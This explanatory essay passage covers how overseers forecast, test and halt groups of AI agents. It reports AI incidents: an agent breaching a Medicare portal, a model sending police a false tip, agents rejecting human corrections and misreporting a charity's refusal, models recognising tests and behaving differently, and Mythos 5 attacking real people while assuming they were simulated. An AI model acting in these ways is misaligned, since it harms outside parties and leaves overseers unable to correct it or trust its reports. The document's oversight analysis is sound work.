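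Shortening the response time is often easier than lengthening the forecast horizon. If forecast errors double every hour, extending the horizon by two hours requires measurements four times as accurate. The operator could gain the same two hours by letting the analyst impose the minimum price without asking.

A distributional forecast doesn't have to pass this test in the same way. If price wars happen in 5% of weeks, the operator can set a permanent minimum price without knowing when the next one will start. The rule is already in force when it's needed, although it also restricts sellers in the other 95% of weeks.

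### How long responses took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long overseers can take to notice a problem. None involved agents adapting to one another, so they are evidence only about response times.

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

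| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

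The second case began on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

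Noticing incidents can also take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed one from January, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This wider search found no further cases as serious.

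In each case the company was searching old records, and live monitoring could be much faster. The harm apparently didn't grow while it went unnoticed, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of the cases it covers minimal. A delay of weeks could matter far more in a group of agents that react to each other. Most of the delay in Australia also came before the agency that could repair the portal knew about the breach. A marketplace has the same weakness if a seller's developer can see that a program is misbehaving but only the operator can freeze prices.

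Misbehaving agents may become harder to notice. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Ensembles and fresh forecasts

An overseer needs to simulate a group of agents 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 times for an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs.

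Rewording an agent's instructions can change the result, so testers can vary the wording as well as the random seed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, advise trying different wordings with the same meaning. They treat an agent with a changed prompt or a new tool as effectively a different agent. If a run costs $40, testing 20 wordings 59 times each costs $47,200. Using a different wording in each of 59 runs costs $2,360 and still has about a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of all runs across wordings. The larger test, with 1,180 runs, would almost certainly catch the failure and would also show which wordings cause it.

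Reid and colleagues also suggest estimating the failure rate in real use by multiplying the rate in a simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, a 2% failure rate becomes 10%. If no run fails, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. But after 100 runs without a failure, the true rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 3%, so a cautious overseer would multiply that figure instead. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer to try to cause them deliberately, such as by adding a faulty agent or cutting off communication.

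Forecasting more often lets overseers use information that didn't exist earlier, as when the first 30 agents' choices revealed which songs would win. It can produce warnings sooner, though it doesn't lengthen the horizon. In the price-war example, forecasting every ten minutes instead of every hour would produce a warning up to 50 minutes sooner. It would also take six times as much computing and create more chances for a false alarm. If 1% of forecasts raise a false alarm, hourly forecasts produce one about every four days, and ten-minute forecasts produce one or two a day.

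### Releasing an agent in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot in the real world, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous one, developers should find out why before going further.

Such a mismatch is easier to recognise if developers write down a forecast first. Suppose a navigation app predicts how busy a road will be, and drivers overreact. If every driver used the app, each day's forecast error would cause an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction the next day. If the effect is proportional to the number of users, the factor is 0.15 when 10% of drivers use the app, 0.375 at 25% and 0.75 at 50%. Errors shrink from day to day at all three stages, so a developer who checked only whether traffic settled would approve a full release,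 but the swings would grow once more than two thirds of drivers used the app.

A developer who had forecast that errors would shrink by at least 80% a day would have seen the forecast fail at the second stage. The three factors also lie on a straight line that extends to 1.5, so anyone who measures how fast traffic settles can find the warning in the pilot.

A staged deployment can't be rushed, because the other agents need time to adapt to the new one. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its model Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring.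 However, Reid and colleagues warn that the extra human supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely.

### Early-warning signs

A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose half of any unusual rise in bicycle-light prices normally remains the next day, so that 6% is left after four days. If recovery slows so that 90% remains each day, 66% is left after four days. Each day's price then resembles the previous day's more closely, and the same random disturbances produce swings about twice as large. An overseer can look for both signs in price logs without a model of the sellers.

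With 30 days of prices, the estimate of the daily carry-over has a standard error of about 0.16, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance. A longer record would make the estimate more precise, but overseers would take longer to notice a real rise.

The usual warning signs don't fit every kind of instability either. Traffic became unstable when the drivers choosing between two roads overshot, so a busy day on one road was followed by a quiet one. An alarm based on days becoming more alike would miss this. An outside shock can also destabilize a healthy system without warning.

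False alarms can outnumber correct ones when the event is rare. Suppose price wars occur in 1% of weeks, and an alarm catches 80% of them but also sounds in 5% of ordinary weeks. In 1,000 weeks, it gives eight correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of alarms are right. Even if a price freeze always prevents a price war, freezing prices at every alarm is worthwhile only if a price war costs at least about seven times as much as a freeze.

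### Automatic halts

When agents act faster than people can respond, only another program can intervene in time. Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically after a large price change. A five-second pause was enough to steady futures prices during the 2010 flash crash, but other halts have had mixed results.

On four days in March 2020, US share trading stopped for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7%. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A pause can therefore give people time without reversing the cause of a fall. The lower closes don't mean the halts failed, because much of the fall reflected real news about the pandemic, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

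A badly designed halt can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before trading halted. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), uses a theoretical model to show how forecasting a halt can help cause it. In the model, volatility rises as the price nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

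Stopping one part of a system can also disturb the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders usually work out what a fund is worth from the shares it holds, which is difficult when some of those shares aren't trading. A marketplace that froze one seller's program might similarly disrupt rivals that used that program's prices as a guide. The safe way to stop an agent also depends on its task. A pricing agent can usually hold its last price for an hour, but a self-driving car can't safely stop in the fast lane.

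For language-model agents, an overseer may need to cut off access instead of sending an instruction. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, where 27 agents work together on long projects. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them and trusted their own records. In a game, they voted out an agent with a technical fault and stood by the vote after an administrator explained what had happened. Kozobarich notes that agents usually accept corrections, and these are single episodes in an uncontrolled setting. But they show why an overseer shouldn't assume that an intervention has worked just because a message was sent.

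### Slower agents, shorter memories and spare capacity

An overseer who controls the design of a system can make it easier to forecast. In the games with random payoffs, halving how fast every player learned roughly doubled the horizon. However, slower learners also take longer to adjust to real changes. If a seller's costs rise and its program closes 20% of the gap to the right price each day, the gap halves in about three days. At 10% a day, that takes almost seven. A seller that slowed down alone might also lose sales to faster rivals, so the operator would probably have to limit everyone's learning speed.

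Shortening the shared memory of the policy-discussion committees made their runs diverge more slowly. A shorter memory may also stop old mistakes from spreading. In the AI Village, agents offered a benefits checker to charities, and one charity politely declined. The agents recorded its reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and later told others that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million people.

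But forgetting also removes information the agents need, and Kozobarich reports that the agents repeated work after incomplete handovers. When a memory file grew too long, they summarised it, and the summaries tended to keep the conclusions and drop the doubts. Unlike deletion, a summary can leave a false claim in place and make it look more certain. An overseer could keep the original records outside the agents' working memory so that people can still check a claim.

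Spare capacity makes delays easier to predict, because delays vary more as a system fills up. Suppose one agent answers customers' requests in an average of one minute, and both the arrivals and the time each request takes are random. In the standard queueing model, the average and standard deviation of a customer's total time are both 1/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the fraction of time the agent is busy. Both are 20 minutes when the agent is busy 95% of the time and five minutes when it is busy 80% of the time. The lower load cuts the standard deviation by three quarters, but the agent handles 16% fewer requests. As on the roads, the benefit lasts only if someone keeps the spare capacity from filling up.

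### Testing agents singly and together

Reid and colleagues summarise the case for group tests: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." In one of their invented examples, a shop has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in them. The first orders more and the second delays the orders, so the first marks every order as critical. The second then requires approval for any order above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The shop loses its bulk discounts and runs out of goods at random, but a test of either agent alone would have shown nothing wrong because each meets its own targets.

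Single-agent tests are still a useful first step. They are cheap to run, can reveal weaknesses that would spread through a group, and provide a baseline for judging whether the group outperforms a single agent. They can also predict a group's behaviour when agents respond to very little information, as in the simulated network where agents saw only a post and the number of contacts who had shared it.

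The guide covers only groups whose agents all belong to one organisation. A marketplace operator doesn't control its sellers' programs and may not know which models they use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) covers more, including agents with conflicting goals. It notes that developers test AI systems in isolation even though they will soon interact. It recommends testing how models cooperate, whether groups gain dangerous abilities that their members lack, and how well simulations match real deployments.

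The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict what a system will do in use. The gap is likely to be wider for tests of groups of agents, since a tester has to reproduce the other agents as well as the task. Reid and colleagues add that short simulations can end before agents have begun to adapt to each other, and that more detailed simulations are harder to match to a particular system.

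### Agents that suspect a test

A forecast made in a sandbox also assumes that agents behave the same way outside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, sets out its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. In other tests that year, AISI found that every model it tried could, when asked, reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use.

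A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure from Anthropic, which examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of transcripts, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

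Without that estimate, an overseer can't correct the forecast. Suppose a pricing agent avoids colluding with rivals 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of sandbox runs, it will avoid colluding in about 98% of them. If it suspects one in only 10% of real cases, it will avoid colluding in about 82% of those. More sandbox runs would only make the 98% estimate more precise. Making some runs look more like real use and comparing them with the rest could reveal the difference.

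A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real. An overseer who dismisses such behaviour as a reaction to the sandbox could therefore underestimate the risk outside it.
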